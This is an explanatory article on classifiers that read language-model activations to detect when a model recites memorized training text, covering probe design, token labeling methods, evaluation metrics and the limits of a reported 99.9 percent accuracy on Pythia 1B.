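# Probes that detect memorized text in language model activations

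## What is a memorization probe, and what does it read?

A memorization probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes a text, and estimates whether the model is reciting that text from its training data. Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, and in doing so they become able to reproduce some passages word for word, such as famous speeches, software licenses, Bible verses and occasionally a private person's details. This recitation can leak personal data, infringe copyright and inflate test scores. An older detection method looks for predictions made with near-total confidence, but models predict stock phrases and simple patterns just as confidently. Probes are meant to find a more specific sign of recitation further inside the model.

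Slonski (2024), in *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models*, gives two examples, both from speeches. One is the start of Lincoln's Gettysburg Address, "Four score and seven years ago our fathers brought forth on this continent". The other is from a less famous speech and includes the words "you will never regret not having passed one more test". Pythia 1B, a small open model, can recite the first but not the second, so a probe should output a number near 1 for the first and near 0 for the second. Slonski deliberately paired two speeches, because a classifier that only recognized speeches could also distinguish Lincoln's from a recipe.

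### From text to activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. Common words are usually one token each, and rarer words are split into several, so "giraffe" might become "gira" and "ffe". The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token.

Pythia 1B is one of a family of models that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues built for research and described in *Pythia* (2023). The models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). The researchers trained them on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and released tools that show which text the models saw at each training step. This openness is a large part of why memorization researchers keep using models this small.

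Pythia 1B first converts each token into a vector of 2,048 numbers, which then passes through 16 layers. Every layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, usually called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. Each block reads the vector and adds its result to it. At any depth, the vector is therefore the original token vector plus the output of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. After the last layer, the model converts the total into next-token probabilities.

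What a layer writes into the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, so a trace of recitation that appears in layer 5 may still be readable in layer 12. The stream's individual coordinates have no special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weight matrices to match, and get a model with identical behavior. A property such as "this is a recitation" could therefore lie along a direction that mixes all 2,048 coordinates.

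A probe can also read MLP neurons instead of the stream. An MLP reads a vector from the stream, expands it into a hidden layer that is typically four times as wide, and writes its output back to the stream. In Pythia 1B, each hidden layer has about 8,192 neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the stream vector and applies a nonlinear function to it. Slonski colored the two speeches by the value of neuron 6181 in layer 10, on a scale from −6 to 2. Values below −1.3 counted as memorized.

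A single neuron with a cut-off value can serve as a crude detector. Slonski wanted a better one, partly because the size of the neuron's value did not reliably track how strongly the model had memorized a token, and partly because nobody designed the neuron to detect memorization and it may respond to other things too. A probe combines many activations and learns from examples how much weight to give each.

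### The linear probe and the two-layer probe

A linear probe computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where h is the list of activations at one position, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a single learned number, the bias. The product w·h means: multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that p can serve as an estimated probability that the token is memorized.

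Suppose a toy model has three activations, h = (2, −1, 0.5), and a probe has weights w = (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and bias b = −0.5. The weighted sum is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1. Adding the bias gives 0.6, and sigmoid(0.6) is about 0.65. The probe therefore classifies this token as memorized at the usual threshold of 0.5, but not at a stricter threshold of 0.9. A probe on the residual stream of Pythia 1B uses the same arithmetic with 2,048 weights and one bias.

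Training finds w and b. Researchers run labeled text through the language model and store the activations, leaving the model unchanged. They start the probe with arbitrary weights and, for each example, penalize it by −log(p) if the token is memorized and −log(1 − p) if it is novel. In the toy case, the penalty is about 0.44 if the label is "memorized" and 1.04 if it is "novel". They then adjust w and b slightly to reduce the penalty. If the toy token is memorized, one step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves w to roughly (0.87, 0.26, −0.38) and b to −0.46, which raises p from 0.65 to 0.69. Repeating this over many examples is logistic regression. *Reason to Rote* (2025), a study of models that had memorized wrong answers to reasoning problems, used a typical setup of 200 passes over the data in batches of 64, with the standard optimizer Adam.

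A probe that computes a single weighted sum cannot detect some patterns. Suppose that a token is memorized when exactly one of two activations is high, and novel when both are high or both are low. No choice of two weights and a bias classifies all four cases correctly. A two-layer probe can detect this pattern because it computes several weighted sums, replaces the negative ones with zero (an operation called ReLU), and feeds the results into a final weighted sum and a sigmoid. Slonski trained both types of probe.

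A two-layer probe with 100 hidden units on Pythia 1B's residual stream has about 205,000 adjustable numbers, against 2,049 for a linear probe, and it can use them to learn quirks of its own training set. *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov's (2021) critical review of the method, describes a check that Hewitt and Liang devised. They train the same probe on randomly assigned labels, which it can fit only by memorizing them, and subtract that score from its score on the real labels. The difference tends to be large for linear probes and small for nonlinear ones. Other researchers cited in the review favor the most powerful probe available, arguing that a weak probe underestimates the information in the activations. That is fair if the aim is to learn whether the information is there at all. Most memorization studies aim to learn whether it is there in a form that is easy to read, and a linear probe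 is better for that.

### Which token does the label describe?

The model uses its activations at position t to predict the token at position t + 1. A study's "memorized" label at position t could therefore mean either that the token at t belongs to a memorized passage or that the model is about to produce the token at t + 1 from memory.

A probe might read whether the current word belongs to a memorized passage or whether the model is recalling the next word. In the middle of the Gettysburg Address, the two readings agree. At "on this", the word "this" is part of the speech and the model is recalling "continent". The readings differ at the start and end of a passage. "Four" is part of the speech, but after that word alone the model has almost no evidence that the rest follows. The last word of a memorized text is also part of the passage, but there is no next word of the passage to recall.

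Slonski treats memorization as a way of predicting the next token, which explains why he labels only the last token of each word. When "giraffe" is split into "gira" and "ffe", the model can predict "ffe" from spelling alone, so we learn little about recall from the position of "gira", even in a famous sentence.

Other studies label larger units. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (Rupa and Andy, 2026) takes the residual stream at the final token of a passage and gives the whole passage one label, so its probe cannot show which words the model would recite. *Reason to Rote* places its probe at the equals sign of an addition problem, before the model has produced an answer, and trains it to output the answer token itself.

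The choice also affects how much evidence a score represents. Slonski's hand-labeled set has 10,000 tokens, but the memorized half comes from only 100 texts. Tokens from one speech share an author, a subject and a style, so fifty of them provide much less evidence than fifty independent observations would.

### Accuracy and its rivals

Accuracy is the share of all items that a probe classifies correctly. The false-positive rate is the share of novel items that it wrongly flags as memorized. Precision is the share of flagged items that are memorized. A probe can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, because precision depends on the base rate, which is how common memorized tokens are in the text.

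Suppose a probe flags 90 percent of memorized tokens and 5 percent of non-memorized tokens. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and each column covers 10,000 tokens.

| | Half of the tokens memorized | One token in 100 memorized |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized tokens flagged | 4,500 of 5,000 | 90 of 100 |
| Novel tokens flagged | 250 of 5,000 | 495 of 9,900 |
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 95.0% |
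| Precision | 94.7% | 15.4% |

Both columns describe the same probe. On the text where memorization is rare, its accuracy is slightly higher, but more than five of every six alarms are false. A probe that never flagged anything would be 99 percent accurate on that text. Slonski's hand-labeled set is evenly split, like the left-hand column. Balanced sets like this are convenient for training but are a poor guide to precision on ordinary text.

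A probe's false-positive rate also depends on which novel texts it is tested on. Rupa and Andy tested one of their probes, fitted at depth 21 of the older model GPT-2 Medium, on 19 legal passages that the model had not memorized but that resembled the memorized ones in style. The probe classified 14.9 percent of them as memorized. At the embedding layer, before any attention or MLP block, the rate was 93.9 percent. Easier negatives, such as random web pages, might well have produced a lower rate.

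The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures how well a probe separates memorized from novel text without requiring a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen memorized item scores higher than a randomly chosen novel one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) reports whole-sequence AUCs of 0.78 to 0.81 on Qwen3-0.6B and 0.90 to 0.93 on Llama-3.2-1B, both small models. The higher value in each range comes from a probe that reads eight directions instead of four. An AUC of 0.78 means that the novel sequence scores higher in roughly one pair out of five. AUC is useful for comparing probes because it does not depend on how common memorized text is, but for the same reason it cannot predict how many false alarms a user will face.

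### In the training data, recitable, or being recited

People ask three things about a text and a model, and often treat the answers as interchangeable.

Membership means that a text was in a model's training data. Anyone can look this up for Pythia, but outsiders have to infer it for most commercial models. *SoK*, a survey of memorization research (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023), notes that a successful inference shows that the model retained something about the text, but not what it retained.

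A text is extractable if the model can produce it when given a suitable start. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) uses a common test, in which the model gets the first 32 tokens of a training sequence and must produce the next 32 exactly, always choosing its most probable token. Hartmann and colleagues stress that such tests find only what known methods can extract. Failing a test is therefore weaker evidence than passing it, since a different prompt or a different way of choosing tokens may extract more.

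A token-level probe tries to detect recitation, which happens at a particular position in a particular text. In most experiments, researchers feed the model a finished text instead of having it write one, and they record its activations at each position. In practice, then, the probe tries to detect whether the model is predicting the next word by recall at that position.

The less famous speech from Slonski's pair shows why membership and extractability need separate names. It may well have been in the Pile, but that is compatible with Slonski's "not memorized" label, so a probe that outputs 0 on it is not wrong. Extractability also differs from recitation. Pythia 1B can recite the Gettysburg Address, but the word "nation" in a news report is not a recitation of it. And if a prompt already contains the full address, the model can copy the next line from a few hundred tokens back without using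 its training data.

A memorization probe is a poor tool for a copyright holder who wants to know whether a company trained a model on her book. Models train on far more text than they can recite, so a low reading would not rule out that the book was used, though a high reading would suggest it was.

### Readable does not mean used

A high score shows that a classifier can tell memorized from novel tokens using the activations, but not which differences it relies on. Rupa and Andy trained probes on a single memorized passage and a single paraphrase of it, and got perfect accuracy on every model they tried because the probes had learned which words were in which text. A score should therefore be compared with a null, which is the accuracy that the same procedure reaches when there is no memorization difference to find. Belinkov makes the general point with an imaginary result of 87.8, which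 nobody can judge as high or low without a baseline, and notes that probes can extract a surprising amount of information even from models with random weights.

Even if the probe passes that test and reads something tied to memorization, the model may not use it. Researchers train the probe after the model, and nothing in the probe's training depends on how the model makes its predictions. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, show how much unused information the residual stream can hold. They gave vision-language models a picture and a yes-or-no question, such as whether the picture contained a blue sphere. Linear probes on the residual stream could recover the colors, sizes and materials of the other objects almost perfectly, though the answer did not depend on them.

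Belinkov's remedy is to change the activations along the direction that the probe reads and check whether the model's behavior changes too. The experiments in his review gave mixed results. In one, edits guided by a probe for grammatical number improved a model's subject-verb agreement. In another, researchers removed properties that probes could read easily, such as parts of speech, and found that the damage to the model's predictions did not correspond to how well the probes had read those properties.

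A probe that finds only a correlate of recitation is enough for filtering recited passages out of a benchmark, provided the correlation holds in the texts being filtered. But switching recitation off by editing the activations requires a direction that helps cause it.

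## How are tokens labeled as memorized or novel?

To train a probe, researchers need thousands of tokens labeled as memorized or novel. The model doesn't come with these labels, so researchers infer them from the text it writes, the probabilities it assigns, or a search of its training data. Labeling mistakes are hard to catch later. If a quarter of the "memorized" tokens are merely easy to predict, a probe can learn to recognize easy tokens and still score well on a test set with the same mistake.

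### The extraction test

The standard test splits 64 consecutive tokens of training text into a 32-token prefix and a 32-token continuation. The passage counts as memorized if the model, given the prefix, generates the exact continuation under greedy decoding, which means always choosing the most probable next token. Researchers do not have to run the test for the Pythia models, because there is a public list of every passage in the Pile that passes it. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) used this list.

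The prefix and continuation lengths are conventions. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes other versions of the test, with prefixes of 50 to 500 tokens and continuations of 50. More passages pass when the prefix is longer, because the model has more clues about which document it is continuing. A longer continuation gives the model more chances to produce a wrong token, which can spoil the match.

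The test also doesn't measure how probable the continuation was. A continuation's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the correct text before it. If every token has a probability of 0.98, a 32-token continuation has a probability of 0.98^32, or about 0.52. At 0.9 per token, it is about 0.03.

For most users of a language model, the software picks each token at random in proportion to its probability instead of using greedy decoding, so the same prefix can lead to different continuations. If one attempt produces the exact text with probability p, then n independent attempts all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

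| Probability of each correct token | One attempt | At least once in 10 | At least once in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.88 | above 0.999 |
| 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.97 |
| 0.80 | 0.0008 | 0.008 | 0.08 |

All four rows pass the greedy test, because a token with a probability above one half is always the most probable token. But a user who samples would almost certainly see the first passage within ten attempts and would probably not see the last one within a hundred.

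Greedy decoding can also miss a passage that the model produces quite often when sampled. Hayes and colleagues show a 50-token continuation in which Pythia 12B ranked the correct token first for the first 36 tokens but second for the 37th. Greedy decoding took the wrong token there and never returned to the text. With sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, the model had a 16.2 percent probability of reproducing the whole continuation, so 13 attempts would give about a 90 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

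Hayes and colleagues' alternative, probabilistic extraction, counts a passage as extractable if n attempts would produce it at least once with a probability of at least p. To calculate this without making the attempts, they run the true text through the model once, multiply the probabilities of its tokens, and use the formula above. The weakness is that somebody has to choose n and p. Hayes and colleagues don't recommend values, because a tolerable risk for a stock phrase may be intolerable for a phone number. With enough attempts, any text with a nonzero probability becomes "extractable". For probe labels, the probability itself is more useful than a yes-or-no classification, because researchers can keep passages with clearly high or low probabilities and discard the rest.

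### Near misses

Both tests require an exact match, so a page recited with one changed comma fails. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Llama 1 13B produced the exact continuation with a probability of 0.1431, but its greedy output differed slightly, so the passage failed the standard test. The exact continuation, the greedy output and one other near copy had a combined probability of at least 0.3579.

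Cooper and colleagues count a continuation as near-verbatim if a few insertions, deletions or substitutions of tokens would turn it into the original. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token continuation has more than a trillion variants with at most two substitutions, which is too many to check. They therefore use beam search, which extends only the most probable partial continuations at each step (keeping 20 works well), and add up the probabilities of the near-verbatim results. This gives a lower bound on the probability that the model produces a near-verbatim continuation. Counting near-verbatim continuations this way raised the share of Wikipedia passages labeled extractable from OLMo 2 32B, an open model, from 1.42 to 2.57 percent.

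Near-verbatim labels include passages that exact tests miss, but they are awkward for training a token-level probe. Where the model's version differs from the original, the model was not about to write the original word, so labeling that word as memorized would be wrong. The researcher has to align the two versions and leave out the positions that differ. A loose tolerance is also risky for formulaic text. A software license with a different year and owner may be only a few edits from thousands of others, so a match is weak evidence of which of them the model has learned.

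### Likelihood and lookup

Researchers can check how well the model predicts an existing text instead of having it generate one. Slonski chose his memorized examples this way. He collected likely candidates, including Bible passages, pledges, song lyrics and nursery rhymes, tested each one by hand on Pythia 1B, and kept those where the model predicted the correct tokens with very high confidence.

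The usual measure of memorization is the loss, which is −log p averaged over the tokens in the text. A low loss can mean that the model memorized the text or that the text is easy to predict. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao et al., 2025) lists several corrections for easy text. One subtracts a second model's loss on the same text. Another divides the loss by the text's compressed size, since repetitive text compresses well. A third uses only the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities, on the theory that even these have fairly high probabilities in a memorized text.

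Average loss can also hide a change in the one token that determines whether a model reproduces a text exactly. In *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts*, Fan, Zhuang and Li (2026) planted 20 artificial codes in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, each after a fixed introductory phrase. Their "probes" test the model's outputs and do not read activations. They then trained the model further on unrelated data and tracked its average loss over the first 20 tokens. In one run, this average changed by only 0.0001, while the share of codes that the model could reproduce exactly fell from 100 to 88 percent, because the model got worse at the last token of the code, which was outside the 20-token window. In another run, the average rose by 0.0150, but about 99 percent of the change came from the introductory phrase, and the model still reproduced every code. These cases show that the problem exists but not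 how common it is, since Fan and colleagues picked them after seeing the results and the drop to 88 percent comes from seven failures on three codes.

If tokens are labeled as memorized because the model assigns them high likelihood, a probe can match the labels perfectly by detecting only the model's confidence. This problem would show up only if the probe were tested on novel tokens that the model predicts just as confidently.

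Researchers can search for a text in the training data when that data is public. Prashanth and colleagues, for example, counted how often 32-token sequences occur in the Pile. A search shows only whether a text was in the training data, not whether the model memorized it, so it is mainly useful for checking other labels. It can confirm that a "recited" passage was in the corpus, or reveal that a supposedly novel control text appears there many times.

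Even this check depends on what counts as the same text. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) uses a common rule, which counts a text as a member of a dataset if the two share at least one n-gram, or run of n tokens. The developers of Llama 3 looked for runs of eight tokens, and OpenAI looked for shared strings of 50 characters when it checked GPT-4. A search with a large n misses copies that differ by a punctuation mark every few lines, while one with a small n flags any two texts that both contain "at the end of the".

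### When an exact continuation is not recall

A passage can appear in the training data and pass the extraction test although the model never memorized it. Prashanth and colleagues give the example "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3". Any competent model can continue this pattern, whether or not it has seen the file. They therefore divide extractable passages into three groups:

- Recitation covers passages with at least six copies in the corpus.
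- Reconstruction covers passages with fewer copies that count upward or repeat a short phrase.
- Recollection covers everything else, and grew from 4.49 percent of extractable passages in the 70-million-parameter Pythia to 11.34 percent in the 12-billion-parameter one.

Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, argue that this division puts some passages in the wrong category. They count a passage as guessed if it follows a counting or repeating template, or if its second half overlaps heavily with its first, scoring at least 0.5 on either of two standard measures. One measure counts shared three-word runs, and the other finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both halves in the same order. All other extractable passages count as recalled. One guessed passage is a list from a build file in which each line repeats a long path, "//staging/src/k8s.io/client-go/informers/",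 and changes only the last part. It has five copies in the Pile, so Prashanth and colleagues' rules classified it as a recollection. A news report about the Germanwings pilot, with 783 copies, counts as recalled under the new rules.

To test the division, the researchers trained small image-recognition networks to classify passages from the attention weights of three Pythia models. These weights determine how much each position draws on each earlier one. They reasoned that groups the model handles differently should be easy to tell apart. Each group contributed 4,000 passages for training and 2,000 for testing. The researchers compared 54 ways of grouping passages by the F1 score of the worst-classified group, which combines precision with the share of a group's members that the classifier finds. Their division into non-memorized, guessed and recalled passages scored 89.0 percent, compared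 with 64.7 percent for Prashanth and colleagues' scheme, which has four groups including the non-memorized one.

Some of that gap comes from having fewer groups to confuse. After the researchers adjusted for chance, the best three-group scheme still scored higher than the best four-group scheme, 83.6 to 63.7. But a three-group scheme with only the simple template rule, and no overlap rule, scored 87.7 before adjustment, almost as high as the best scheme. The result therefore supports separating predictable passages from recalled ones better than it supports this exact boundary. The test is also somewhat circular, because repetition in a text shows up as diagonal lines in the attention weights, so a group defined by repetition should be easy to spot there however the model produces the continuation. Dentan and colleagues' networks also classified about 7 percent of the recalled passages as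 guessed.

Dentan and colleagues describe the share of extractable passages that models guess rather than recall as significant. If every extractable passage is labeled as memorized, the probe will be trained partly on lists and templates that the model could have guessed.

#### Removing the text and training again

A more direct way to test whether a model must have seen a text to complete it is to remove the text from the training data and retrain. Liu and colleagues trained models of 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They prompted the models with the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether they produced the next 25. The 1.6-billion-parameter model completed 151,598 of these passages exactly. The researchers deleted those passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed up to 40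 percent of them.

Liu and colleagues searched the data for a few of the surviving passages, chosen at random, and found near copies of every one, so the 40 percent figure does not mean that 40 percent of extraction labels are wrong. A copy that differs by a single comma would escape a deletion that looks only for exact matches, and a model could still learn the passage from it. Deleting everything that shared even five consecutive tokens with a target reduced the surviving share to about 1 percent, mostly patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case in which a model composed an unfamiliar text word for word, so the patterns are the false positives in the strict sense. Near copies also make lookup unreliable, because a researcher who finds no exact match for a text in the corpus may label it novel even though the model has memorized it.

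A second experiment shows the weakness of lookup more clearly. The researchers took recent texts of about 250 tokens, made up to 2,000 corrupted copies of each by replacing tokens with random ones, and trained existing models on the copies. A model with only 500 million parameters learned to complete the original exactly even when about half the tokens were replaced, although a search for runs of several tokens would have found almost nothing.

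#### Counterfactual memorization

Counterfactual memorization turns the same idea into a number. For a text x,

mem(x) = (average score on x of models trained with x) − (average score on x of models trained without x)

where the score measures how well a model predicts x. Suppose models trained with a counting sequence predict 95 percent of its tokens and models trained without it predict 93 percent. Its counterfactual memorization is 0.02. For a phone number that models predict 90 percent of the time after training on it and 1 percent otherwise, it is 0.89. The extraction test might pass both.

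Training a new pair of models for every text would take too much compute. Feldman and Zhang introduced a more efficient design in 2020, and *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) applied it to language models. Many models are trained on different subsets of one corpus, so that each text is in some subsets and absent from others, and the same models can be used for every text. According to the survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), the 2021 study used 400 models, and the highest scores went to unconventional texts: passages in capitals, tables, bulleted lists and multilingual text. The models and training sets were orders of magnitude smaller than those of GPT-3, let alone current systems.

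The definition also fits poorly with the texts that memorization probes usually learn from. If a researcher removes one copy of the Gettysburg Address from a web corpus, hundreds of others remain, so models trained with and without that copy will recite it equally well. The score will be close to zero even though the model is plainly reciting. To get a sensible score, the researcher has to remove every copy, including near copies, which Liu and colleagues' results suggest is difficult.

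*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) proposes a substitute that needs no new training. It divides the probability of a continuation after its own prefix by its average probability after thousands of random prefixes from the same data. If a name has a probability of 0.6 after its own prefix and 0.2 on average, the ratio is 3, and the name was fairly likely even without that prefix. If the average is 0.00015, the ratio is 4,000. In the paper's examples, a passage ending in "special prosecutor Leon Jaworski" scored 3.0, while a line from a data file ending in "South Atlantic Sea Zone" scored 4,052.

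On 50 passages, the ratio had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorization, which was measured using 50 retrained copies of a small GPT-2. On the largest Llama and OPT models tested, between 55 and 90 percent of the passages that counted as memorized by probability alone had low ratios. The share was about 40 percent for a set of 50-token continuations that each occur only once in the Pile.

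These shares are probably too high for passages that pass the 32-token test. Tiwari and colleagues deliberately set a low bar for "memorized by probability alone". A four-token name qualified at a probability of 0.01, or about 0.32 per token, and a 50-token continuation at 0.0001, or about 0.83 per token. They also chose the cut-off for a low ratio, based on the average ratio of some easily predicted texts. Still, the highest share came from four-token names, which is a reason for caution about token labels, because a correct prediction is weaker evidence of memorization when the text is shorter.

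### From passages to tokens

An extraction test produces one label per passage, but a token-level probe needs a label for each token. The simplest solution is to give every token its passage's label, but this introduces several kinds of error.

The test applies only to the second half of a 64-token passage. The model receives the first 32 tokens and writes the next 32, so the test provides no evidence that it could have produced the first half. In a longer text, the researcher can repeat the test further along, using tokens from one continuation as the prefix for the next, but the first 32 tokens of the text always remain untested.

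Many passages are also only partly memorized. A web page may quote two sentences of a famous speech and then discuss them. Slonski handled this by manually labeling only the stretch that the model had memorized. Passages that fail the greedy test need the same careful labeling. In Hayes and colleagues' example, 49 of the 50 tokens in the continuation were the model's top prediction when it was given the correct preceding text. A researcher who used the greedy test to find novel text would label all 50 as novel, and the probe would be penalized for each token it correctly recognized as memorized.

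Some tokens can be predicted without memorizing the passage. The clearest case is the end of a split word, which is why Slonski uses only the last token of each word. Whole words can be predictable too, as in Lincoln's "conceived in Liberty, and dedicated to the proposition that all men are created equal". Grammar makes "to" very likely after "dedicated", and a reader of the Declaration of Independence can supply "equal" after "all men are created" without knowing Lincoln's speech. "Proposition" is harder to predict because few sentences that begin this way continue with it. Labeling the whole passage gives all three words the same label.

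Dentan and colleagues' results suggest that this mixture is normal in recalled passages too. The final layers mostly draw on the few tokens just before the current one there. The researchers connect this with earlier work by Huang, Yang and Potts, who found that the prefix triggers recall of only some tokens in a memorized continuation. The model predicts the others using its ordinary knowledge of language.

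Comparing two models can help identify tokens that are evidence of recall. In a hypothetical test on the Gettysburg Address, if the model under study gives "proposition" a probability of 0.97 and a reference model that never saw the speech gives it 0.02, the token is good evidence of recall. If the probabilities for "to" are 0.97 and 0.95, the researcher can exclude it. Excluding it is safer than labeling it novel, because the model may still recall "to" as part of the speech, and recall and grammar lead to the same prediction there. The method is easier to apply to obscure passages, since almost any model trained on web text has seen the Gettysburg Address.

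Slonski took at most 100 tokens from each text so that a long document like the US Constitution would not dominate the training set. Without this limit, a probe could do well by learning the vocabulary of one document.

### Choosing the novel text

A probe can learn any difference that separates its memorized examples from its novel ones, so the choice of novel text determines which differences it can learn. Suppose the memorized example is the 23rd Psalm in the King James translation, which the model can recite. The table shows four kinds of novel text that a researcher could compare with it.

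| Kind of novel text | Example | What a probe could learn instead of recitation |
|---|---|---|
| Random text | A product page for a bicycle pump | Religious words, old grammar, verse layout |
| Failed extraction | A verse from a minor prophet that the model cannot continue | How confidently the model predicts the text |
| Matched control | A little-known hymn of the same age and length | Confidence, and small differences in subject or meter |
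| Generated look-alike | A new psalm about a lighthouse, written by a language model | Habits of machine-written prose |

Random text is the easiest source of novel examples. Prashanth and colleagues compared extractable passages with the first 64 tokens of a random 3 percent of the sequences in the Pile. That suited their goal of learning how memorized text differs from ordinary text, but it is risky for training a probe because the differences are so large. They found that recited prose was mostly website boilerplate, religious text, software licenses and other legal language. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also found many licenses among the 25-token continuations that a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model could reproduce exactly. A probe that had only learned to recognize licenses and scripture would score well against random web pages. Slonski warns against random negatives for this reason.

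Nearly all text qualifies as a failed extraction, meaning a passage that the researcher has confirmed the model cannot recite. Dentan and colleagues cite an estimate that language models memorize up to 1 percent of their training data, so failed extractions drawn from the whole corpus are close to a random sample. They are much more useful when they come from the same sources as the memorized passages, so that licenses, for example, are compared with licenses. Passages that the model can almost recite are then likely to be common, and the researcher should use the probability of the continuation to remove them.

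Matched controls account for differences in genre. Slonski paired each of his 100 memorized texts with one, as with the two speeches described earlier. Pairing by hand is slow, which limits the number of texts, and it doesn't control for the model's confidence. Pythia 1B will predict Lincoln's next word with more certainty than an unknown senator's. To test whether a probe relies on this difference, researchers need novel text that is just as predictable, such as a numbered list or a string of stock phrases.

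Language models can produce controls in greater numbers. Slonski describes asking a powerful model either to write a text with the same format and style but different content, or to rewrite the memorized text repeatedly until nothing memorized is left. Rewriting gives the closest match, and Rupa and Andy's paraphrased controls are similar. However, a rewrite that stops too early may keep a phrase like "The Lord is my shepherd", so that a few recited tokens are labeled "novel". An extraction test on the finished control may miss a fragment that short, but a search of the corpus for short runs of tokens can catch it.

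Each of the four kinds of text also works well for testing probes trained on the others. If a probe trained on psalms and product pages flags the lighthouse psalm as memorized, it has learned to detect religious verse. If it flags a list of Roman numerals but not the lighthouse psalm, it is more likely detecting the model's confidence.

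## How accurate are probes that label individual tokens?

Slonski reported that his token-level probes on Pythia 1B reached an accuracy of 99.9 percent. Training them took two million labeled tokens, far more than he could label by hand, so he found a neuron that matched his judgment well and used it to label the rest. The 99.9 percent therefore measures how often the probes match that neuron's labels, and their accuracy at detecting memorization is less certain.

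### Finding a neuron that separates the classes

Slonski ran his 10,000 hand-labeled tokens, from 100 memorized texts and their matched controls, through the model. He recorded the activations and ranked each one by Cohen's d, which measures how far apart two groups are relative to the spread within them:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / SD_pooled

SD_pooled = √( ((n₁ − 1)SD₁² + (n₂ − 1)SD₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2) )

Here M, SD and n are the mean, standard deviation and number of tokens in each group. If a neuron averages −3 on memorized tokens and 0 on novel ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, then d is −3. The sign only shows which group has the higher mean.

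Slonski counted an absolute d of 1 or more as effective separation, which is a low threshold for a detector. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the best cut-off for a d of 1 classifies only 69 percent of tokens correctly, and 99 percent accuracy requires a d of about 4.7. Nine other statistics gave him similar results.

The MLP neurons had the largest proportion of separating activations. The best neuron in layer 10, apparently neuron 6181 from the two colored speeches, classified 99 percent of the tokens correctly with a single cut-off.

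Pythia 1B has about 131,000 MLP neurons, and Slonski scored the best ones on the same tokens he had used to find them, but luck cannot explain the result. Even if a neuron's activations on all the tokens in a text rose and fell together, leaving only 200 independent observations, the best-scoring of 131,000 neurons with no relation to memorization would reach only about 68 percent. The neuron must therefore respond to some real difference between the two groups of texts, though that difference may not be memorization, because the controls are not matched for the model's confidence.

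### Labeling two million tokens with neuron 1857

For the large-scale labels, Slonski switched to another neuron. Some activations that separated his two groups tracked something broader, such as the model's certainty about the next word. He therefore tested the candidates on repeated text, factual recall and simple patterns, all of which he labeled as not memorized. Neuron 1857, also in layer 10, gave the most reliable results, but he does not report its accuracy.

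He then ran 200,000 documents from SlimPajama, a large public text collection, through the model. The documents had about 400 million tokens and included no code from GitHub. He counted a stretch of text as memorized if it had at least ten tokens and the neuron's activation was on the memorized side of its threshold at every one. He identified novel text the same way, using the other side of the threshold. He again used only the last token of each word, and he excluded any sequence labeled memorized with an average loss above 2, because recited text normally has a much lower loss.

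The final dataset contained one million memorized and one million novel tokens. Linear and two-layer probes trained on each type of activation reached 99.9 percent accuracy on a validation set taken from the same data.

### What the 99.9 percent measures

A probe trained on the MLP neurons of layer 10 has neuron 1857 among its inputs, so it can score 100 percent by giving every other neuron zero weight and setting its bias to match the threshold.

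Probes on the residual stream can compute the neuron's value, although they don't receive it directly. Slonski seems to have recorded his neurons before the nonlinear function, because his values go down to −6, while GELU, the function Pythia uses, never produces anything below about −0.17. At that stage, a neuron is a weighted sum of the stream, so it is itself a linear probe, apart from a step that rescales the stream. A probe trained on the residual stream at the input to layer 10 could learn the same weights as neuron 1857.

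A probe that agrees closely with the neuron also can't be much more accurate than the neuron. Suppose the neuron mislabels 1 percent of a set of tokens and the probe disagrees with it on 0.1 percent of the set. The probe then mislabels between 0.9 and 1.1 percent of the set. A validation set labeled by the same neuron can't reveal the errors that the probe and neuron share.

The ten-token rule makes the labels cleaner and the test easier. It removes isolated misfires, but also every stretch where the neuron fires inconsistently, such as the opening words of a recitation or a passage the model has only partly memorized. A newspaper article that quotes "We hold these truths to be self-evident" contains only seven recited words, usually too few to count. A probe that labels every token in a document must handle all of these cases, which the 99.9 percent figure excludes.

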